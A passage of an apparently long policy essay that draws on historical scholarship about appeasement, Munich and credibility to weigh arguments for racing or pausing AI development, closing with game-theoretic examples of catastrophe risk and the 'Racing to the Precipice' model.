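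R. A. C. Parker's *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) accepted much of the revisionists' evidence but still concluded that Chamberlain was at fault. Parker agreed that money and strategy restricted Chamberlain's options, and rejected the charge that he had recklessly neglected rearmament. But he argued that Chamberlain chose conciliation over resistance whenever he had the choice. Parker thought Chamberlain should have formed a close alliance with France, which other countries, including the Soviet Union, could then have joined, and that his refusal to do so ended any chance of effective deterrence.

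The main objection is that this alternative might also have failed. Andrew Stedman examined several policies, including alliances and faster rearmament, and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler. Charmley asked why countries that feared the Soviet Union would have joined an alliance with it. Parker acknowledged in 2000 that evidence of Stalin's intentions was still lacking, although Michael Jabara Carley, who worked in the Moscow archives, was sure that Britain could have had a Soviet alliance in the summer of 1939. Parker's argument is convincing about Chamberlain's preferences but weaker on whether a different prime minister could have prevented the war.

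### The argument that Britain was buying time

The political scientists Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argued that much of this debate rests on a mistaken view of what appeasement was for. A government may appease to settle a grievance for good, to concentrate on a more dangerous enemy, or to gain time to arm and find allies. They thought Britain was mainly trying to gain time. Its leaders understood the Nazi threat, did not expect concessions to prevent war for ever, and believed that rearmament would reverse Germany's military advantage by the end of the decade.

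There is good evidence from early 1938 that Chamberlain wanted time to rearm. He told a Cabinet committee that March that Britain was "in no position from the armament point of view" to fight, and his private letters to his sisters are consistent with what he said in public. From the same evidence, the political scientist Christopher Layne thinks Chamberlain wanted Britain to become strong enough to deter Germany and avoid a war, rather than to fight one.

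Chamberlain's conduct after Munich is harder to explain if he was only buying time. In an interview with History Hit (2019), the historian Tim Bouverie says that ministers urged Chamberlain to speed up rearmament and he refused, on the grounds that he had brought back peace. Chamberlain may have been buying time in the spring but come to believe in his own agreement by the autumn.

Another problem, according to Pischedda, is that Germany gained more from the policy than Britain did. On an index that combines military, industrial and demographic strength, Germany's share of the great powers' capabilities rose from 14 to 24 per cent between 1934 and 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5 to 13 per cent. From the autumn of 1936, British intelligence reported that the German army and air force were growing faster than Britain and France could match.

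He explains this by "competition neglect", the tendency to focus on one's own progress and forget that competitors are progressing too. Ministers compared Britain's forces with Germany's when they imagined a war that year, but when they imagined a later war, they thought about the new fighters and guns Britain would have by then. Pischedda's evidence comes mainly from Cabinet discussions in 1937 and 1938, and minutes are a limited guide to what ministers were thinking. But the exchange of 22 March is what the theory predicts, because somebody asked about the relative position and the others answered about Britain's.

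Competition neglect could affect either side of the AI debate. A supporter of a pause might consider the safety research a year would allow but forget what a rival could build in that time. Supporters of racing might estimate the advantage of reaching a capability first without considering that the rival will speed up in response.

### War in 1938 or 1939

If Britain and France had refused to give way at Munich, and Hitler had attacked anyway, they would have fought a weaker Germany than they did a year later. Murray has made the most detailed case for this. In September 1938 Germany had three armoured divisions with light tanks, compared with six a year later and ten when it invaded France in 1940. It had barely enough divisions for a major campaign in Czechoslovakia, and only a handful to defend its western border. The Westwall, its line of fortifications facing France, was at an early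 stage of construction.

The Czechs would have been harder to defeat than the Poles were. They had about 30 divisions, according to the official history, though The Spectator (1997) puts the number nearer 20. Their equipment was modern, and mountains and fortifications protected much of the border. Murray accepts that their strategic position seemed hopeless, so the argument depends on how many men and aircraft Germany would have lost in beating them, and how much of the Czech arms industry the fighting would have destroyed.

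Czechoslovakia's allies are the weakest part of the case for fighting in 1938. France was bound by treaty to help and far outnumbered the Germans in the west, but its army planned for a defensive war and its air force was in very poor condition. Even Murray thinks France would have made few attacks. The Soviet Union had no border with either Germany or Czechoslovakia, so its troops would have had to cross Poland or Romania. According to Ragsdale, in *Soviets and Munich Crisis*, the Czech president, Edvard Beneš, feared that the Soviets would not help unless France did. Murray reports that Poland hoped to attack Germany if Britain and France went to war, and to take some Czech territory if they did not, as it ended up doing.

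Stalin could have helped just by staying out, because in 1938 he had no pact with Hitler. Soviet supplies softened the effect of the British blockade in 1939 and 1940. In a war in 1938, Germany would have faced the blockade without those supplies, while its oil stocks were almost exhausted and Romania was threatening to stop exports. That October a German defence committee reported that continuing the crisis beyond 10 October would have made an economic "catastrophe inevitable". Murray does not think the economy would have collapsed in a war, but he doubts it could have supported a major one.

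Britain's air defences are the best argument for waiting. In 1938 Britain had five squadrons of Hurricanes and a partial radar chain, which were not enough to fight the Battle of Britain. But Germany could not have fought it then either, because its fighters could not escort bombers to Britain from German airfields. Even in 1940, flying from northern France, they could barely reach London. A German air force staff officer thought that in 1938 the force could inflict only pinpricks on Britain.

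Sources differ on how ready the German bombers were. Murray says that little more than half of the air force's planes were fit to fly that summer. The official history gives 1,040 of 1,128 bombers as serviceable on 26 September, at the height of the crisis. The air force may have repaired many bombers as war approached. Even so, more than a third of its bomber crews had not finished their training, and the bombers still needed bases closer to Britain.

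To get those bases, Germany had to defeat France or at least take Belgium, and the Munich agreement helped it do so. After March 1939 it had enough captured Czech weapons to equip four infantry divisions, and more for the Waffen-SS, the Nazi party's own army. Three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked France in 1940 had Czech tanks. Germany also gained the Skoda arms works and stocks of raw materials and foreign currency. In the west, France's advantage in divisions fell from about five to one in 1938 to two and a half to one in 1939.

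So Germany gained more from the extra year. Britain's new fighters and radar were vital in 1940 because France had fallen, and the extra year had made it easier for Germany to defeat France. Even in the air, where Britain improved most, Pischedda calculates that the German force grew by 179 per cent between October 1938 and September 1939 and the British force by 91 per cent.

Murray's 1984 book went too far when it called the outcome of a war in 1938 "inevitable". In 2014 Murray wrote more cautiously that nobody can predict how the various countries would have behaved. The biggest unknown is politics, because Churchill did not win over the House of Commons until March 1939, after Hitler had broken the Munich agreement. Britain would therefore have been much less united if it had gone to war in 1938, and none of the military comparisons measures the value of the unity it gained by waiting.

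A much longer delay might have favoured Britain. German rearmament, which Tooze describes as "unbalanced" and lacking strategic direction, was already straining the economy. *Populo Spring 2019* reports that in October 1938 Hermann Göring, who ran the economic plan for rearmament, announced a "gigantic" new arms programme. Three months later Hitler had to cut the armed forces' steel by 30 per cent and their aluminium by 47 per cent. Britain's reliance on economic strength eventually worked, but Tooze notes that it did so only in combination with the United States and the Soviet Union, and that it failed to deter war.

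### Hitler and premise 1

Hitler fits premise 1, that the rival will not restrain itself whatever we do, better than almost any other leader. In a study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, Record argues that Hitler could be neither appeased nor deterred. He got the Sudetenland at Munich and took Prague less than six months later. In 1939 Britain guaranteed Poland and publicly warned that it would honour the guarantee, and he invaded anyway. He also saw the risk of waiting more clearly than the British Cabinet did. When his generals objected in 1938 that the army was not fully prepared, he replied that by the time it was, Germany's opponents would be prepared too.

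This makes Churchill's account a problem for the restraint argument. If a firm coalition could easily have stopped Hitler in 1938, then his behaviour depended on what other countries did, and premise 1 is false even of him. If nothing could have stopped him, premise 1 is true of him, but then appeasement did not cause the war. It affected when Britain fought and how strong Germany was by then, which bears on premise 2. People who cite Munich often want to conclude both that firmness would have prevented the war and that the enemy could not be influenced.

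Hitler's conduct is also a poor basis for predicting how rivals in general will behave. A government that expected every ambitious rival to act as Hitler did would have refused the naval bargain with Japan.

Even so, Munich offers something important to defenders of the restraint argument. Chamberlain knew that Germany was dangerous but still misjudged Hitler. Murray thinks the real lesson for democracies is that they find it hard to believe some regimes do not reason as they do. After the losses of the First World War, British and French leaders could not imagine that anyone would consider another war a realistic option. They learned they were wrong only after giving up the Czech army and its fortifications, when it was too late to reverse the concession. A country that paused AI development because it trusted a rival to do the same could also discover its mistake too late, and the more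 ruthless the rival, the more harm the mistake would do.

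## Whether concessions invite aggression

The general lesson people usually draw from Munich is that giving way to a threat brings more threats, both from the state that made the first one and from others that were watching. DiMuccio (1998), in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, complained that journalists, politicians and even many prominent scholars took this view for granted and ignored the research. That research suggests the rule holds for some rivals and fails badly for others.

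### The deterrence model and the spiral model

The political scientist Robert Jervis described two kinds of rival in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his deterrence model, a state makes concessions hoping that an aggressor will behave better, but the aggressor concludes that threats work and makes new demands. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that when the conceding state finally stands firm, the aggressor may not believe it and may push too far and set off a war, so firmness from the start would have been safer.

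In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be secure, and each arms because it fears the other. Each knows its own weapons are defensive and assumes that everyone else knows this too, so it sees the other's weapons as proof of hostility. Threats make a frightened rival arm faster, so conciliation is safer.

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, argues that Jervis never spelled out what drives a spiral. A state may know that its defences will alarm others but see no other way to be safe. It may threaten others in the false belief that threats make them compliant, and when they resist, conclude that it was too mild. Or it may harm another state's interests without realising it and treat the reaction as unprovoked. Better information could prevent wars that come from misjudging others, but not wars between states that understand each other well but cannot both be safe.

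The usual counterpart to 1938 is 1914, the best-known case of a war that governments may have entered largely out of fear. According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), Austria and Germany attacked mainly because they believed events were moving against them. *Realism is an attitude, not a doctrine*, an essay excerpted on Upcarta, treats 1914 as the standard image of overreacting to a threat and 1938 as the standard image of underreacting to one. It warns that neither "can safely be dismissed".

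Neither year fits its model exactly. In July 1914 the German government expected Britain to stay neutral, so a clearer British threat might have helped prevent the war. British officials had also been arguing about German intentions for years. In 1907 one of them, Eyre Crowe, compared concessions to Germany with paying a blackmailer, three decades before Munich made the idea famous. His colleague Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal, and Jervis thinks it is still uncertain whether the view that guided British policy was correct. He agrees with the scholars who think only war could have stopped Hitler.

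The memory of 1914 also helped to produce the Munich Agreement, because British and French leaders applied a lesson from the First World War to a rival it did not fit. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, describes how they came to see that war as a mistake caused by overreaction and rigid diplomacy, which made them more conciliatory towards Germany in the 1930s.

### Telling an aggressor from a frightened rival

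The two models predict different responses to a concession. A frightened rival that has gained some security should ease off, while an aggressor should ask for more. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) summarises a formal model that the political scientist Robert Powell built around this idea in 1996. In it, a declining state faces a challenger whose aims are unclear. The state should concede if those aims are limited, but if they are unlimited it should fight as soon as possible, because its position will only get worse. Conceding first can show which is true, but the state loses some of its military advantage by doing so.

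Britain learned Hitler's aims by making a concession at Munich and seeing what he did next, but this led to the loss of the Czech army and its fortifications. A smaller concession would have tested his aims with less loss. Even a good test can mislead, because a frightened state may seize territory as a buffer and an aggressor may wait a few years between demands.

Leaders can also ask whether the rival's demands match the grievance it claims, and whether it has good reason to be afraid. Van Evera thinks states often misjudge whether that fear is justified because they believe a flattering version of their own history. He advises them to study how the rival sees its interests and to be honest about their past conduct towards it.

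Jervis is pessimistic about how much any of this can achieve. A state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with every record open. His example is Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would arm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. Vansittart was right, but Jervis doubts that he had better evidence than the military officials who disagreed with him, or reasoned better from it. Vansittart's own explanation, that he "knew the Germans better", does not help a leader choose between two confident advisers.

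### How Germany judged British and French threats

If concessions ruin a country's credibility, the effect should be clearest in the 1930s, when Britain and France backed down repeatedly while Germany watched closely. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) uses evidence of German decision-making during the crises of that decade to test two theories of how leaders judge a threat. The first is that they look at whether the threatening country has kept its word before, and the second is that they look at whether it has the power to carry out the threat now and enough at stake to do so.

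Press found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. His book *Calculating Credibility* (2005) extended the test to American and British judgements of Soviet threats over Berlin from 1958 to 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. According to HuffPost, most of the evidence supported the theory that credibility depends on present power and interests, and very little supported the theory that it depends on past actions. Press concludes, in a passage quoted by Dartmouth, that a country able and willing to carry out a threat will be believed "even if the country has bluffed in the past".

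He also noticed an inconsistency, which The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* discusses. Leaders take great care over their own record because they assume their enemies are studying it, yet pay little attention to their enemies' records.

The German case is less decisive than it looks. Hitler told his generals in August 1939 that their enemies were worms and that he had seen them at Munich, which fits the popular lesson that concessions invite aggression. Jervis also says that Hitler doubted that summer whether Britain would fight. But it is hard to separate the effect of concessions from that of the balance of power in the 1930s, because Britain and France kept conceding while the balance moved against them.

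The concessions also shifted the military balance, since the Allies lost the Czech army at Munich. So Munich may have made the next attack easier by weakening the Allies, not by making Britain look weak-willed. If Press is right, a leader considering a concession should worry most about what the rival could do with it.

### The case that reputation matters

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo challenged Press's approach in 2015. They argued that studies of crises miss the main benefit of a reputation for firmness, which is that it deters some rivals from starting a crisis at all. They also objected to treating reputation and interests as separate explanations, because others judge a country's interests partly by its past actions. In a statistical study of disputes between states, they found that a country's past behaviour was closely linked to whether others started new disputes with it. This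 is probably the best evidence for the popular rule that concessions invite aggression, although a country that has backed down may also attract challenges because it was weak to begin with.

Evidence from individual cases is mixed. The United States withdrew from Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of its servicemen in Beirut in 1983. Treisman notes that in 1996 Osama bin Laden called the withdrawal a sign of American softness, and that Saddam Hussein mentioned the bombing in a speech a few months before he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Soviet leaders, however, drew no conclusions about American resolve from the withdrawal. It seems to have encouraged people who hoped to do something similar, but not a superpower in a very different position.

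The theoretical case for keeping a reputation for toughness comes from economics. A chain store faces possible competitors in many towns and can start a price war whenever one opens. Each price war costs the chain more than it gains in that town. But if competitors are unsure whether the owner enjoys a fight, even an owner who doesn't may fight the first one to frighten off the rest. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, modeled this in 1982. In their models, giving in to one competitor reveals that the owner doesn't like to fight, and the remaining competitors then open stores too.

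### Conceding to one challenger to deter another

Treisman changed one assumption in the chain-store argument by supposing that fighting uses up the means to fight again, which is usually true of states.

In his model, a defender faces two challengers, one after the other. Each challenger decides whether to concede a stake worth *t* or challenge the defender. A fight reduces each side's payoff by *k*. A strong defender wins the stake if it fights, while a weak one wins nothing. Only the defender knows whether it is strong, and the challengers believe it is with probability *p*. After one fight, a strong defender can win only *t*/*a* from the second challenger, where *a* is greater than 1.

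Treisman then works out when each policy deters the second challenger:

- If fighting did not weaken the defender, a policy of always fighting the first challenge could deter when *t* lies between *k* and *kp*/(1 − *p*).
- If fighting does weaken it, that policy can deter only when *t* lies between *ak* and *akp*/(*a* − *p*).
- Conceding to the first challenger can deter the second when *t* lies between *k* and the smaller of 2*ak* and *kp*/(1 − *p*).

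For example, suppose the stake is 3, each fight brings a loss of 1, the first fight halves what a strong defender can win in the second, and the challengers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the defender is strong. If the defender fights the first challenger, the second can expect to lose at most 2.5 by attacking (1.5 of the stake plus 1 from fighting). That is less than the 3 it would lose by giving in, so it attacks. If the defender concedes to the first challenger instead, the second has an 80 per cent chance of losing 4 by attacking. Its expected loss is then 3.2, which is more than 3, so it gives in.

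A strong defender would also have conceded here, so the concession does not reveal weakness. Such a defender would end up with 2.5 if it fought both challengers, but would keep 3 if it conceded to the first. With these numbers, always fighting the first challenge would not deter the second, whatever the stake. Treisman also finds, surprisingly, that the more willing the next challenger is to fight, the stronger the case for conceding to the first.

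The model differs from Munich in an important way, because its first challenger takes the concession and disappears, while Germany came back stronger. Treisman accepts that conceding is never rational if the challenger wants to destroy the defender in one go. He argues that it may still help against a challenger with unlimited long-term aims, as long as each demand is limited and the defender needs its forces elsewhere, which was part of Britain's reasoning in the 1930s. But this argument assumes that the concession adds little to the challenger's strength, and the Munich concession strengthened Germany considerably.

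### Concessions that worked and a reputation that did not

Treisman's historical cases are hard to reconcile with the view that conceding always invites attack, though he does not present them as a test of the model. Between 1895 and the early 1900s, Britain gave way to the United States three times. It agreed to arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, accepted America's right to build a canal across Central America, and essentially accepted the American position on the border of Alaska. The Saturday Review, a British newspaper, warned that "perpetual surrender only means further demands". But Britain was more worried about France and Russia, and from 1899 it was also fighting a war in South Africa that eventually took 300,000 troops.

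In 1898, between the first of these concessions and the last, British and French expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan, where both countries wanted control of the upper Nile. When the British navy mobilised, France backed down. Britain's retreat over Venezuela two years earlier had evidently not persuaded the French that it would retreat again. The outcome also fits Press's account, since Britain had a strong navy and cared a great deal about the Nile.

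Spain tried the opposite policy in the seventeenth century. From 1618 its ministers believed that it had to answer every challenge to preserve its reputation, and that losing one territory would lead to losing the rest. Nobody could doubt that Spain would fight, but its campaigns in Italy took money from its army in the Netherlands, where funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks, captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal. Other problems, including plague and economic depression, also contributed to Spain's decline, but its experience is still good evidence that a reputation for fighting does little to protect a visibly exhausted country.

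Stephen Rock's *Appeasement in International Politics* (2000) compares British concessions to the United States around 1900 and to Germany in the 1930s, Allied concessions to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, and American concessions to Iraq before 1990 and to North Korea up to 1994. Britain's concessions to the United States clearly succeeded. Treisman reports that Rock found no evidence that giving way on one issue had brought harsher American demands on another.

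Rock mainly advised governments to know the adversary, because misunderstanding the other state and its leaders had contributed a great deal to the failures of appeasement. *Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005) quotes Rock's remark that "Not every state that makes demands has unlimited ambitions." But following this advice requires knowledge that Jervis thinks leaders often cannot get. Britain had an easier task with the United States than with Hitler, because the Americans wanted specific things and had no plan to dominate Europe.

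### Munich in later decisions

American presidents have applied the Munich lesson to many different rivals. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman thought communism was acting "just as Hitler and the Japanese had acted". His administration had considered the Korean peninsula unimportant to American security, but now it sent troops. South Korea survived, which makes this one of the better decisions the analogy has supported.

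The same analogy did serious harm within a few months, because the deterrence model that had been a good guide to North Korea was a bad guide to China. The American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, was warned by his superiors that China might enter the war if his forces went too far north. According to Khong, he protested that stopping short of the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, would be appeasing the Chinese as Britain had appeased Hitler. China did enter the war and drove his army back. Van Evera uses the advance to the Yalu as an example of a spiral, because the Americans failed to see that China considered it vital to keep them away from its border.

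In 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, seized the Suez Canal. Anthony Eden, by then Britain's prime minister, compared the seizure to Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland and saw it as the first step in a larger plan. Britain and France sent troops. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected the comparison and put strong pressure on both countries to withdraw. Nasser kept the canal, and no campaign of conquest on Hitler's scale followed. Eden misapplied his first-hand experience of the 1930s, even though he had understood Hitler better than most people did at the time.

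Two years earlier, Eisenhower himself had cited the failure to stop Hitler when he appealed for joint action with Britain in Indochina. President Lyndon Johnson made the same comparison as he considered sending large forces to Vietnam. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." More than 50,000 American soldiers died, and the United States lost the war. Laos and Cambodia also came under communist rule in 1975, but Thailand did not. Jervis concludes that the great spread of communist influence that Washington feared never happened, nor did the expected loss of faith in American resolve.

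Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the analogy changed again, becoming an argument against waiting. Record quotes Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, arguing in 2002 that a strike on Hitler at the time of Munich would have meant an immediate war, but that "Later was much worse". When an interviewer raised the evidence about Iraq's weapons, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, mentioned Hitler and argued that countries which waited for more evidence in the 1930s had contributed to millions of deaths. The invading forces found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

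Iraq in 2003 was a poor match for Germany in 1938. Record points out that twelve years of war and sanctions had already broken Iraq as a military threat. It was also not asking for territory or any other concession. Its opponents were demanding that it account for its weapons, so the argument had shifted from refusing to appease a threat to attacking before one appeared. The analogy better fits Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, when President George H. W. Bush said that "Appeasement does not work". Iraq had seized a neighbour, and a far more powerful coalition drove it out.

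### Whether analogies change decisions

Leaders might cite Munich only to sell decisions they have already made. Khong tested whether this was true of Vietnam. He counted the analogies that American officials used in public and in private between 1950 and 1966, read the records of their meetings and interviewed many of the people involved. He then compared what each analogy implied about the stakes, the chances of success and the morality of acting with the options that Johnson's advisers accepted or rejected.

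The private records matter because officials had less need to persuade the public when they spoke in private. On 21 July 1965, President Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send another 100,000 troops to Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against sending them, and three of his colleagues attacked his case. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?"

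Khong found that analogies affected which options seemed reasonable. Munich made withdrawal from Vietnam look like the start of a larger war. He gave even more weight to the Korean War, which suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam but also that a full-scale attack on the North might bring in China. Together, the two analogies favoured Johnson's decision to send troops and increase the pressure gradually.

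The officials knew about the differences. Ball had explained in 1964 that South Vietnam had a much weaker government than South Korea and faced an insurgency rather than a conventional invasion. He thought France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a better guide. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not another Munich. Khong explains why Ball and Mansfield failed to persuade Johnson by citing psychological research that found that once people have an analogy in mind, they use it to interpret new information and tend to overlook what does not fit.

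The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* offers the more sceptical explanation that people who use historical analogies have usually made up their minds already. Khong's evidence from private meetings partly counters this, since Lodge had no public to convince there. But people also use analogies to win arguments among colleagues, and Cold War commitments might have led Johnson to the same decision without the analogy. Khong makes a stronger case that analogies narrowed the choice than that they caused the war.

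The historian Ernest May had reached a harsher conclusion in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). According to Khong, May documented many cases in which American policymakers used analogies, argued that the analogies had almost always misled them, and suggested how they might use history better. In Khong's view, May's chapter on Korea remains the most persuasive account of how the 1930s influenced Truman.

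"Almost always" may reflect the cases people study as much as the analogies themselves. Jervis observes that historians and political scientists prefer to study conflict, so they know little about how well states understand one another when relations are good. A successful threat may leave no trace because the attack never comes. Successful concessions also attract little attention, and people tend to call them diplomacy rather than appeasement. A list of wars therefore cannot show how often either policy succeeds.

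The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the most famous success for firmness, but its lesson is mixed. President Kennedy publicly cited the 1930s as a reason to act against unchecked aggression. In private, he also worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914, which he took as a reason to leave the Soviets a way out, and about appearing to launch a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. These worries helped persuade him to blockade Cuba instead of bombing the missile sites. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

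### Questions to ask of a Munich comparison

- **Would this concession satisfy the rival?** The best sign is whether its demands have stayed within the grievance it claims. Saying that it is a dictatorship does not settle the matter.
- **Could the rival be acting out of fear?** If so, firmness may produce the attack it is supposed to prevent, as it did near the Yalu.
- **What would the rival gain in strength?** Border fortifications and a share of a canal's revenue are very different things to give up.
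- **Who else is watching, and is their situation similar?** Treisman thinks Margaret Thatcher had a point in 1982 when she said that losing the Falklands might encourage challenges to Gibraltar and Belize, where Britain's stakes were comparable. He sees much less sense in Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility worldwide depended on Nicaragua.
- **What would a fight here leave undefended elsewhere?** Spain's ministers rarely gave this enough weight.
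- **What would firmness have achieved in 1938?** Khong warns that the analogy simply assumes it would have stopped Hitler. Anyone who relies on it should also explain why firmness would work against the rival they face now.

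## When the technology endangers the side that builds it

Premise 4 is that a rival's lead would be worse than the danger of continuing to develop AI ourselves. The interwar record provides little evidence on this, because battleships did not endanger the countries that built them. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm everyone, including the country that built it. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, a country that wins the race by hurrying faces the same risk of losing control of AI as the countries it beat.

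Continuing to develop AI and stopping are therefore both dangerous, and nobody knows the quantities that determine which is worse. A small example shows which quantities matter.

### A worked example

Our country and a rival each decide whether to race or pause. A catastrophe gives both a payoff of 0. Without one, our payoff is 100 if both race, 100 if both pause, 110 if we alone race and 60 if the rival alone races. The rival's payoffs mirror ours. The expected value of each outcome is its payoff multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. All the numbers are illustrative.

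If the technology posed no danger to the country building it, as with battleships, each country would race whether or not the other did, because racing would give it a score of 110 rather than 100 in one case and 100 rather than 60 in the other.

Now suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both pause, 8 per cent if only one races and 10 per cent if both race. If the rival pauses, racing gives us 0.92 × 110 = 101.2 and pausing gives us 0.95 × 100 = 95. If the rival races, racing gives us 0.90 × 100 = 90 and pausing gives us 0.92 × 60 = 55.2. Racing is better either way, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 90, although both would have got 95 by pausing together.

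Suppose instead that the risk is 30 per cent if one country races and 50 per cent if both do. If the rival pauses, racing is now worth 0.70 × 110 = 77, less than the 95 from pausing too. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.50 × 100 = 50, more than the 0.70 × 60 = 42 from pausing alone. Each country therefore does best to match the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would pause if it were sure the other would too.

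If the risk from both sides racing rises to 60 per cent, racing against a rival that also races is worth only 0.40 × 100 = 40. Pausing while the rival races is still worth 42, so pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

| Risk if both pause, one races, both race | Both pause | We alone race | Rival alone races | Both race | Our best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 100 | 110 | 60 | 100 | Race |
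| 5%, 8%, 10% | 95 | 101.2 | 55.2 | 90 | Race |
| 5%, 30%, 50% | 95 | 77 | 42 | 50 | Match the rival |
| 5%, 30%, 60% | 95 | 77 | 42 | 40 | Pause |

The rival is equally ambitious in every row, and only the danger of the technology changes. Comparisons with Munich focus on the rival's character, so they leave out that danger, which determines the answer here.

The example assumes that both countries agree about the risk. If we believe the bottom row and the rival believes the 5, 8 and 10 per cent row, we pause and it races. The more frightened country falls behind, even though the rival means no harm and has only judged the danger differently. This is a good reason to be cautious about pausing alone, and it helps explain why Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, wants people who worry about AI to make China "properly scared" too.

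### When pausing alone beats racing

Suppose the rival is going to race. Let *R* be the value to us of a race that both sides survive, and *L* the value of letting the rival race alone and surviving that. Let *p*₂ be the risk of catastrophe if both race and *p*₁ the risk if only the rival does. Pausing alone beats racing when

(1 − *p*₁) × *L* > (1 − *p*₂) × *R*

Our stopping is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than *R*/*L*. With the payoffs above, that is 100/60, or about 1.67. If a two-sided race had a 50 per cent chance of ending safely, our stopping would have to raise that chance above 83 per cent. Even if our stopping removed all the danger, it would be worthwhile only if the two-sided race carried a risk above 40 per cent.

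This apparently strong result for the restraint argument depends heavily on valuing the rival's lead at 60. On a scale from catastrophe at 0 to a safe race at 100, that value means accepting a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe to prevent the lead. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that is an extraordinary gamble. Someone who would accept only a 10 per cent risk should put the rival's lead at 90. Faced with a two-sided race that carried a 20 per cent risk, that person should favour stopping alone if it cut the risk to below about 11 per cent.

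Anyone who relies on premise 4 should therefore be able to say how large a risk of extinction they would accept to keep China from leading. Bessent and Andreessen both call a Chinese lead the greatest risk, but neither gives a figure.

Another problem is that the example favours a mutual pause by assuming that it sacrifices nothing. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on a long AI winter, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a mutual pause is worth less than 100, the case for it weakens. With risks of 5 per cent for pausing together and 10 per cent for racing together, the pause has to be worth at least 94.7 for both sides to prefer it. With risks of 5 and 50 per cent, 52.6 is enough. The losses from a pause therefore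 matter much more when the danger is small than when it is large.

### What experts think the risk is

The best-known figures come from a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024. Smith reports that the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The mean was between 15 and 20 per cent, pulled up by high answers. Later, smaller surveys found similar numbers.

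Some people closer to the work are more worried. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. The most worried expect almost any attempt to build superintelligence to end in disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, finds their arguments good but not fully convincing.

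Many informed people think the risk is small. A median of 5 per cent means that about half the researchers who answered that question gave 5 per cent or less. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and thinks companies can reduce the danger after that by spending more on monitoring and delaying when something looks risky.

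So a fair range for the central estimates is 5 to 20 per cent, with serious people well outside it in both directions. None of these figures is a measurement, and they do not separate the risk of a two-sided race from the risk of one country racing alone. The condition depends on that distinction, but we can still use the figures to test premise 4. If a two-sided race carries a 20 per cent risk, and our stopping would remove all of it, stopping alone beats racing only if we value the rival's lead above 80. At 10 per cent, we would have to value it above 90. Someone who values a Chinese lead at 60 is therefore right to reject a unilateral pause on any estimate in that range.

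The same person should usually want a mutual pause. If pausing together would cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, a mutual pause is worth 95, compared with 80 for racing together. Expert opinion therefore supports an agreement much more strongly than it supports stopping alone.

### How racing creates the danger

The example takes the risks as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which the danger comes from the competition itself. They made these assumptions:

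- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so a team can get ahead by cutting precautions. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
- The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
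- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which is a loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they choose complete safety.

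With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

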